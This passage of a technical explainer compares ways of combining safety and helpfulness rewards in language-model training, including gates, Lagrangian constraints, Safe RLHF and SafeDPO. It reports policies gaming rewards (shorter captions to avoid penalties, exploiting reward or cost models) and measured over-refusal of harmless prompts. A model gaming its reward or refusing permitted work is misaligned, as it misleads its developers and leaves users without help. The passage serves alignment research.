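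A policy may also pass a gate by doing less. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues rewarded the language quality of an image caption only if its length was within a certain range of a reference caption's. With only an upper limit, captions were 39% shorter than the original model's, about as short as with no length rule, apparently because short captions contain fewer mistakes. Adding a minimum of half the reference length fixed this. The equivalent for a safety gate is a minimum level of helpfulness, which makes the gate close to an all-or-nothing reward.

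Answers in mathematics are also either right or wrong, while reward models give continuous scores. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared gates with multiplication on continuous scores. Gates at several thresholds did worse and made responses too short, which the paper attributes to instability caused by the hard cutoff. This favors multiplication when the safety judge can distinguish degrees of harm.

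### Llama 2's switch between two judges

Meta combined a safety reward model and a helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* (2023) with a rule that switched between them:

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tags marked prompts that might provoke unsafe responses. Meta rescaled the result before training. The rule resembles a safety gate, but each response's reward uses only one of the two scores.

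The tag determines which response to the car question earns the most, though C doesn't earn the most in either case. If the prompt has the tag, only safety counts, and the flat refusal earns the most. If it doesn't, all three responses clear the 0.15 cutoff, so only helpfulness counts, and the full answer earns the most.

The low cutoff was a weak safeguard for untagged prompts because it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, although 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. The switch could also rank responses incorrectly. On an untagged prompt, a refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10 would earn less than an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14.

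Meta tested the effect of safety data by increasing it from zero to about 100,000 samples while holding helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples. Safety improved and average helpfulness held steady, according to Meta's own reward models. The model refused more legitimate requests as safety data increased, but the refusal rate reached only about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Meta varied only the amount of safety data, so these results don't show how much the switch contributed.

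### Vetoes for confirmed errors

A veto is a gate that withholds credit when a response contains a particular fault but adds none when the fault is absent. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used one in *V-Rubrics* to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Each question had a rubric of about seven criteria. Half of the main reward was for the correct final answer and half for the weighted share of positive criteria that the response met. If the judge confirmed that the response contained one of the pitfalls listed in the rubric, such as a common hallucination, the response lost both halves.

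In the sum that Gunjal and colleagues used, a response containing misinformation could still earn 0.82 by meeting every other criterion, whereas under a veto it would earn nothing. V-Rubrics gives no reward for avoiding a pitfall, so a cautious but empty response gets no credit for its caution.

The veto applies only to confirmed errors, so a response keeps its credit if the judge's output is missing or unreadable. This protects good responses from software failures but lets some unchecked errors through. A developer using a veto for serious harm might prefer to withhold credit when the check fails. The judge checks each criterion against the response's text without seeing the image, so a mistake in a pitfall's wording can make a correct response lose all its credit.

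Training with rubrics gave an average score of 67.7 on general and knowledge tests, compared with 66.3 for training on the final answer alone. Crediting each criterion separately raised the average to 68.0. Tian and colleagues did not train a version without the veto, so the veto's share of the gain is unknown.

### Making a refusal depend on a correct reason

*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) uses a different gate to reduce the reward for blanket refusal. Before answering, the model writes a short hidden plan that labels the prompt as benign, an attempt to obtain harmful content, or an attempt to extract secret instructions. A response is safe if it answers a benign prompt, or if it refuses or deflects either of the other two kinds. A safe response earns +2 if the plan is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. An unsafe response after a correct plan earns −2.

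The team compared this gate with a weighted sum of the same component scores, using a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.0% | 1.0% |
| Supervised examples | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Supervised examples, then weighted sum | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| Supervised examples, then gate | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The gate did better on both measures, with figures averaged over three training runs. Much of the improvement in over-refusal came from undoing a problem that the supervised examples had introduced. The benign test prompts were ordinary conversations, not risky-sounding questions. The team added the gated reward on top of a weighted sum, so the gated version put more total weight on safe behavior as well as making one reward depend on another.

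The gate also gives an unsafe answer with a wrong plan a higher score (0) than a safe answer with the same wrong plan, so the other terms in the reward have to restore the right order. The method needs a correct label for every training prompt, but the label for the question about keyless cars would depend on who was asking.

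## Limits on average harm enforced by a Lagrange multiplier

With a constraint, a developer decides before training how much harm is acceptable on average, then trains the policy to be as helpful as possible within that limit. With weights, cutoffs and gates, the developer instead chooses the numbers in a formula and finds out after training how much harm the policy does.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the developer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

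### From a limit to a weight

Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. It has one reward to maximize and one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected value. When judges score each complete response once, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; E[h] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[c] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, h is helpfulness, c is the cost and d is the limit. For the question about keyless cars, let the cost be 1 − s. The cost is then 0.8 for the full answer (A), 0 for the flat refusal (B) and 0.2 for the general answer (C). Requiring an average safety of at least 0.6 means setting d to 0.4.

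The usual method turns the limit into a price. It combines both parts of the problem in a single expression called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = E[h] - \lambda\,(E[c] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier is λ. Training looks for the policy with the highest L when λ is chosen to make L as low as possible. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ can make L arbitrarily low. If a policy keeps within the limit, the lowest possible L is its average helpfulness. The policy with the highest minimum L is therefore the most helpful one within the limit.

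In practice, two updates alternate. With λ held fixed, the term λd is the same for every response, so the policy gets an ordinary reinforcement learning update with the reward h − λc. Then the multiplier moves according to the average cost of recent responses, ĉ, with a step size of η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{c} - d)\big)$$

At any moment, the policy is training on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. A multiplier of λ is equivalent to a weight on helpfulness of w = 1/(1 + λ). The difference from a fixed weighted sum is that the developer chooses the limit on average harm and the algorithm finds the weight.

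The table follows the car question with η = 1 and λ starting at 0. For simplicity, the policy always switches completely to the response with the highest reward. The reward for B stays at 0.10 throughout.

| Step | λ | Reward for A | Reward for C | Response given | Average cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.52 | A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
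| 3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.44 | C | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | A | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.44 | C | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Steps 4 to 6 then repeat forever. Over each cycle, the average cost is exactly 0.4 and the average helpfulness is 0.73. But no single policy in the cycle achieves this, because one breaks the limit and the other two are less helpful than the limit allows.

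### When the right weight leaves a tie

The best single policy does all the time what the cycle does on average. It gives A one time in three and C otherwise. The matching multiplier is 2/3, or w = 0.6, where A and C both earn 0.47. As in the earlier tie between A and B, every mixture earns the same, so the weight alone doesn't determine the mixture. Many different limits even share the same multiplier:

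| Limit on average cost | Best policy | Average helpfulness | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Half B, half C | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | One sixth A, the rest C | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | One third A, the rest C | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | Half A, half C | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | Always A | 1.00 | 0 |

The multiplier measures how much helpfulness the developer could gain by relaxing the limit. Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the best possible helpfulness by 0.067, which is 2/3 of the extra 0.1.

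*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that some constrained problems can't be solved with any fixed weights. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much time as possible at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

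Now suppose the robot earns 1 for each moment at the base and a fixed weight for each moment at a site. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays at that site forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that the alternating updates meet the limits when averaged over time, provided some policy can meet them with some margin. The average reward comes close to the best possible, and smaller steps bring it closer. But this guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies, and a developer releases only one, which in the car example would be pure A or pure C.

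One remedy is to save every policy in the sequence and pick one at random, which is impractical for large models. The team instead makes the multiplier an input to the policy and keeps updating it during use. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) similarly gives the policy a running record of where it stands relative to the limit. For a chatbot, updating the multiplier during use would mean judging live responses, and whether the chatbot gave someone a guide for thieves would depend on what it had recently told other users.

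A KL penalty breaks the exact tie by giving every multiplier a single best policy. A very small penalty hardly helps, though, because a slight change in the multiplier still changes that policy sharply. Suppose β is 0.001, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, and the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability. The fully trained model then produces A 73% of the time with a multiplier of 0.665, but only 12% of the time with 0.670.

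The tie should matter less with a large and varied set of prompts. At a given multiplier, one answer clearly scores best for most prompts, so the policy can reach the harm limit by answering some questions fully and others cautiously. But the average depends on the mix of prompts. If half of them ask for essays with zero harm, a policy can answer every car question with A and still average 0.4.

### Oscillation in robot tasks

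Most of the early evidence on these updates comes from simulated robots. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper behind Safety Gym, argues that a developer can't tell in advance which fixed penalty will produce a given level of safety. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behavior, and too large a penalty may keep the robot from learning anything. The paper also notes that safety improvements usually stop being useful past some point, which a limit can express directly.

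The experiments compared several algorithms on 18 tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Each time step with an unsafe interaction counted as 1, and the limit applied to the average total per episode. Two of the algorithms were PPO and the related TRPO, each with a multiplier added. Another was CPO, which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. All figures are relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores unsafe interactions.

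| Algorithm | Task reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier nearly enforced the limits, but CPO did not. OpenAI called this result surprising because it overturned an earlier finding. Enforcing the limits with the multiplier reduced the task reward by two thirds or more. Some of that loss was unavoidable because hazards often lay on the way to the goal, but the table doesn't show how much.

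The multiplier also tends to overshoot. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most Safety Gym environments. This happens because the ordinary update adds up past violations. When the policy first breaks the limit, the total is still small, so the penalty arrives late. By the time the policy is back within the limit, the total is large and takes a while to fall, so the policy becomes too cautious. Then the penalty drops too far and the cycle starts again.

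Engineers know this behavior from controllers that respond only to accumulated error. The standard cure is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the accumulated (integral) one:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial)$$

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each constant K sets the strength of one term. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost even before it reaches the limit.

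In the car example, the proportional term can keep the policy at a mixture of A and C, which a fixed weight can't do. Suppose the accumulated part of λ is 2/3 and K_P is 1. If the policy gives A half the time and C the other half, the average cost is 0.5, so λ rises to 0.77 and C earns more than A. If the policy gives A only a fifth of the time, the average cost is 0.32, so λ falls to 0.59 and A earns more. In both cases, a policy that changes gradually will move back toward giving A a third of the time.

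In the experiments, adding the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and allowed higher rewards with fewer violations. The derivative term removed the overshoot in one difficult task. Simply raising the multiplier's learning rate also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the task reward fell.

The units of the scores matter less here than in a weighted sum. Multiplying all helpfulness scores by ten changes neither the limit nor the best policy. But in the car example, the multiplier would have to reach 6.7 instead of 0.67, which takes about ten times as many steps at the same learning rate. Stooke and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling the cost's part of each update to match the reward's.

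PID control adds settings to tune. According to the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the multiplier oscillates if the proportional term is too strong and responds slowly if it is too weak. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) warns that the running total of violations can grow very fast when the limit is tight and the policy starts out unsafe, and uses a weighted average instead. But by the paper's formula, this average returns to zero once the policy meets the limit exactly, so a small violation must remain to keep the multiplier above zero.

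Oscillation is more dangerous for robots than for language models. A robot that breaks its limit during training can injure someone, which is why Ray and colleagues measured costs over the whole run. When a language model writes something harmful in training, usually only the judges read it, so the main risk is that training ends at a bad point in the cycle.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to helpfulness and harmlessness in a chatbot. Crowdworkers first labeled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for other annotations that recorded a single overall preference.

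The team, at Peking University, trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. It trained a separate cost model, C, to give the more harmful of two responses the higher score and also to put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. The cost model's training minimized

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(k_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(k_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here y₁ is the more harmful response, y₂ is the less harmful one, and k is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The last two terms fix the zero point, which is arbitrary in an ordinary preference model, so that a numerical limit has a clear meaning. A cost of 0 corresponds to an estimated 50% chance that a response is unsafe, and a cost of −3 corresponds to about 5%.

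Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. They set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, so the limit had to be tuned, as a weight would. An average cost also doesn't determine what share of responses are unsafe. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −4 and one dangerous answer with a cost of +6 average −3.

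The team started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, the team collected new responses and annotations, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest policy and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

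Helpfulness and harmlessness both clearly improved, but they probably would have improved under other rules too, given three rounds of new data and a starting model that was so often harmful. Two smaller comparisons give better evidence about the design. Training on a single overall preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than the full method did. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost also improved harmlessness much less, so the rankings of more and less harmful responses seem to have been useful.

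### Were seven fixed weights a fair test?

To test the effect of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a fixed weight. They trained policies on the reward R − νC, where R is the helpfulness score and ν is 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of Safe RLHF.

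The seven weights run from 0.01 to 100, but only two fall between 0.5 and 5, the range that matters. The invented scores for the car question happen to divide the weights in the same way, with A winning at 0.01 and 0.5, C at 1 and 2, and B at 5, 10 and 100. As that example showed, a small change in a weight can switch the favored response. An adaptive multiplier can settle at any value between those tested.

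Theory also gives reason for caution, because a fixed weight could produce the best policy within a limit. That policy maximizes the weighted sum at the right multiplier. Any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal, so no other policy can beat it on both average scores. If Safe RLHF beat all seven policies on both qualities, its advantage must have come from how training proceeded or from differences between the two models' scores and GPT-4's judgments.

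A changing weight might well help training, because it could push hard for safety early on and then ease off before the policy starts to exploit the cost model. The KL penalty may also have made a difference. Safe RLHF divides its combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the penalty's relative strength constant. If the fixed-weight runs used R − νC as written, a larger weight would have weakened the penalty relative to the rest of the objective.

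A fairer test would train again with the weight fixed at the value where the multiplier settled. The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen weight does a lot of damage and that a multiplier can avoid such weights, but much weaker evidence that a multiplier is better than a carefully tuned fixed weight.

### Limits on how far to trust a reward model

A limit can also keep a policy from over-optimizing a reward. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the generated line matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. The final evaluation averaged several other measures of text quality and diversity.

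When the team trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score first rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point, because beyond it the reward is no longer a good proxy for quality. The best pair of values for the two rewards together differed from the two separate turning points and worked better as a target.

They then trained policies to stay as close as possible to the starting model while bringing both rewards to their proxy points. In one version, each reward had to reach at least its proxy point. In another, each had to match that point exactly, so its multiplier could become negative and lower a reward that had gone past it.

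Both versions scored higher than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was fairer than the one in Safe RLHF in one respect, because PPO used the best weights from ten runs and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. However, the constrained policies had the added advantage of a target at which to stop. A baseline that penalized deviations from the same targets with fixed weights did worse than both constrained versions, which suggests that the adaptive weights helped too. The exact-match version also held up better than PPO in training runs three times as long.

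Not every form of constraint helped. A version that maximized the rewards while keeping each below its proxy point did worse, apparently because training was unstable. The limits also had to be accurate. When they were 10% too low, the policy improved quickly but leveled off at a lower score, and when they were 10% too high, it optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful.

Finding the limits requires some access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues used automatic measures in place of human ratings and showed that a search could adjust the limits within a single training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model and used a second reward model as the standard of quality to locate the proxy point. If the two models share errors, the limit will reflect those errors.

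### Finding the multiplier by search

In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat constrained training as training against the worst multiplier in a set. They tested their algorithm on Safe RLHF's data with a model of only 70 million parameters, and the algorithm converged as their theory predicted. Because the experiment tested convergence, it provides little evidence about which method produces better chatbots.

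*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Safe RLHF problem but leaves the language model unchanged. It scores the model's responses by r − λc, where r is the reward model's score and c is the cost model's. The simplest version samples several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

The method finds λ using the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with r − λc as the reward. This policy's average cost never increases as λ rises. The method can therefore sample responses to a small calibration set of prompts, estimate the average cost at different values of λ, and repeatedly halve the search range until the cost matches the limit. The multiplier cannot oscillate because nothing is being trained. The estimate can be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration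 set.

Chittepu and colleagues report a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, with the best-of-several version approaching the results of models fine-tuned for the purpose. Their method calculates a fixed weight from a stated limit. This suggests that training could also take less computation if a developer estimated the weight from the starting model's responses beforehand, then adjusted it only if the policy's measured cost drifted from the limit.

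## Limits on each response and limits with stated confidence

Safe RLHF limits the average cost because Dai and colleagues considered a limit on every response too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. For the question about keyless cars, the policy could meet the average limit of 0.4 by giving the full answer (A) one time in three and the general answer (C) otherwise, for a helpfulness of 0.73. If every response must have a safety score of at least 0.5, the policy can never give A, so it always gives C and helpfulness falls to 0.6.

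### Limiting the chance of a failure

A chance constraint is a compromise between the two. It limits the probability of an unacceptable response:

$$P(s < 0.5) \le \delta$$

At δ = 0.1, the policy can give A 10% of the time, which raises average helpfulness to 0.64. At δ = 0, the constraint becomes a limit on every response. The idea comes from the operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning language models.

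By comparison, with costs between 0 and 1, a policy could meet a limit of 0.4 on average cost and still fail the 0.5 safety standard nearly 80% of the time.

A Lagrange multiplier can enforce a chance constraint too, because the probability of failure is the average of a variable that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the car example, the penalty lowers A's reward by λ and leaves the rewards for the flat refusal (B) and C unchanged, so C has the highest reward once λ exceeds 0.4. As with an all-or-nothing reward, a response that barely fails is penalized as much as a disastrous one.

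With several safety criteria, the developer can set a limit δ on the probability that a response fails at least one of them. At least a share 1 − δ of responses must then pass them all, which puts the conjunction in the constraint instead of the reward. An all-or-nothing reward maximizes the rate at which responses pass every criterion, while the constraint only sets a minimum for that rate, and once it is met, training can optimize for helpfulness.

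Separate limits on each criterion are a clumsy substitute for a joint limit. To guarantee that no more than 1% of responses fail one or more of ten criteria, the developer would have to limit failures on each criterion to 0.1%, since the failures might all occur on different responses.

### Removing the credit for extra safety

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones under an average limit. In its example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5, which average −2.5 and so meet a limit of zero, even though the second response exceeds it.

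They fix this by replacing each cost c with max(c, 0). The two costs become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. Since no response can now have a negative cost, the average can be zero only if every response meets the limit. Training rewards safe responses for helpfulness alone and subtracts a penalty proportional to cost from the reward for unsafe ones, so more severe violations still get larger penalties.

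This also removes one incentive to refuse. With the ordinary cost, a multiplier above 2.5 makes B more attractive than C, because C still has a cost of 0.2. If only the cost above 0.5 counts, C has no penalty, and no multiplier makes B the better choice. However, the usual update can raise the multiplier but never lower it, because the average violation is never negative. A few responses that are mislabeled or that training fails to correct could keep raising it.

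Peng and colleagues tested the idea on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses.

### Fixed penalties and when they are exact

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply the same cutoff to the average instead of to each response, and keep the weight on the penalty fixed:

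$$E[h] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; E[c] - d\big)$$

Safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. The advantage is that there is no multiplier to adjust during training.

Such a penalty is exact if the policy that does best under it is also the best policy within the limit. The table gives the value of this objective in the car example, with a limit of 0.4:

| Penalty weight λ | Always A | One third A, the rest C | Always C |
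|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The best policy breaks the limit when the penalty weight is 0.5, but at 1.0 it is exactly the policy that is best under the limit. The switch comes at 2/3, the multiplier from the previous section, because each extra unit of cost gains at most 2/3 of a unit of helpfulness. An ordinary fixed weight of 2/3 leaves every mixture of A and C tied, whereas this penalty makes the right mixture the only best one at any weight above 2/3.

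A large enough weight is exact if some policy's cost is strictly below the limit and training can reach any mixture of responses. B, a flat refusal, has a cost 0.4 below the limit and is at most 0.9 less helpful than any other policy, so any weight above 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, is large enough.

Pandit and colleagues prove a looser result: if rewards are no larger than R in absolute value, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit. In the car example, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a weight of 100, although any weight above 2/3 would be exact.

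The stated bound is also too small by a factor of two when rewards can be negative. Suppose the cost limit is 0, and the policy can give either a response with reward −1 and cost 0 or one with reward +1 and cost 0.15. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem gives a weight of 10. The second response then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the first response's −1, so the policy chooses it and exceeds the limit by 0.15.

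The team chose a moderate weight by experiment. A very large weight would make training erratic. With a weight of 10, the update would favor B whenever the average cost was over the limit and switch to A as soon as it fell below.

The team also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model. They argued that comparisons can outweigh the safe and unsafe labels, since five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. A safe response can then get an unsafe score just because the others were safer. They trained their cost model on 2,500 labeled responses and no comparisons.

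In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their policy beat Safe RLHF's on harmlessness by 677 to 455 and on helpfulness by 602 to 503, with the rest tied. On 120 attempts to trick the models, their policy gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF's gave 22, but the judge was the new cost model, which had also been used to train their policy. On XSTest, where people judged the responses, the gap was much smaller, with 416 of 450 responses judged appropriate for their policy and 400 for Safe RLHF's. Because the cost model and the penalty changed together, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the penalty.

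### Limiting the worst cases

Another approach looks at the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called RAD, based on first-order stochastic dominance. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed, the new policy should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{new}}(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q$$

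where "ref" is the starting model. In other words, its best responses must cost no more than the starting model's best, its median response no more than the median, and so on up to the worst.

Suppose the starting model always gives the clumsy compromise (D), which has a cost of 0.5. An even mixture of A and B has a lower average cost, 0.4, but its worse half has a cost of 0.8. The mixture therefore fails the test, while always giving C passes.

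RAD does not enforce this condition directly. It adds up the improvements across the distribution and requires the total to reach a minimum κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The function w(q) sets how much each part of the distribution counts. With equal weights, the mixture of A and B scores 0.25 from its better half, and the formula leaves out the 0.15 that its worse half adds to the average cost. The mixture would pass at κ = 0.2, even though its average cost fell by only 0.1. The equal-weight version is therefore looser than a requirement to cut the average cost by κ. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't guarantee dominance, but report that the part left out typically shrinks toward zero during training.

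The constraint becomes more useful when the worst cases get more weight. If only the more harmful half counts, the mixture of A and B shows no improvement and fails the constraint. Putting all the weight on the worst share of responses gives the average harm of that share, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, three times with each set of weights. The first column below shows the share of responses that the learned cost model classified as safe. The second shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated each RAD model less or more harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts.

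| Training | Counted as safe | Less harmful / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, one point in the distribution | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, worst cases only | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as the formula would suggest. The versions that emphasized bad outcomes did somewhat better, although several HarmBench figures varied by six points or more between runs. The version that counted only the worst cases also scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, as measured by the reward model, while the version with exponential weights scored about the same.

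### Building the priority into preference data

A developer can also prioritize safety before training starts by changing which response in a pair is labeled as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other response, compared with the starting model.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs ranked by helpfulness, in which each response also has a safe or unsafe label. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, keep every pair and give it a target:

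$$\text{target} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,S_{\text{more}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{\text{less}} - \alpha$$

S is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. "More" and "less" refer to helpfulness, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. A positive target makes the more helpful response relatively more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | SafeDPO | Bi-factorial target |
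|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep | +0.5 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep | +1.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap | −1.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard | −0.5 |

Suppose annotators label response A unsafe and responses B and C safe. The order by helpfulness alone is A, C, B. Both methods reverse the two pairs that contain A and leave the third unchanged, so the order becomes C, B, A. Safety takes strict priority, as it does with a safety gate, and helpfulness determines the order only among responses that are equally safe.

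In theory, SafeDPO enforces a limit on every response. Its objective gives unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy never produces them. When there is a KL penalty, no finite penalty on unsafe responses can achieve this, because any response the starting model might give keeps some probability. Kim and colleagues calculate how large a penalty is enough to keep unsafe responses below a given rate. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, the starting model is safe at least half the time and β is 1, a penalty of 7.9 keeps unsafe responses below one in a thousand, and 14.8 keeps them below one in a million. But these results describe the ideal policy, which training on about 27,000 pairs can only approximate.

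The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. "Filtered" means they removed pairs whose preferred response was unsafe, without swapping any.

| Training | Harmless prompts fully or partly refused | Unsafe prompts that got a harmless response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
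| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing bad examples helped little, so the policy evidently needed pairs that ranked a safe response above an unsafe one. SafeDPO eliminated the harmful responses in this test but refused about four times as many harmless prompts as Safe RLHF. This extra caution appeared mainly on prompts designed to provoke refusals. On ordinary test questions from the training dataset, five human annotators found almost no difference between the two methods. They gave SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF 0.932 and 0.497.

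The bi-factorial method has a weaker aim. Zhang and colleagues show that, with particular constants, it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$(p_{\text{safe}} + \bar{p}_{\text{safe}})\,\big(p_{\text{help}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

p_safe is the probability that the response is safe, p̄_safe is the average of that probability over the policy's responses to the prompt, and p_help is the probability that people find the response more helpful than another response from the policy. This reward is a soft conjunction, but the added constants keep an unsafe response from scoring zero. If the policy gives A, B and C equally often, they receive rewards of 0.89, 1.11 and 1.67. The full answer (A) has the lowest reward, but it is only a fifth lower than the refusal's (B), so this method doesn't limit how often the policy may give the full answer.

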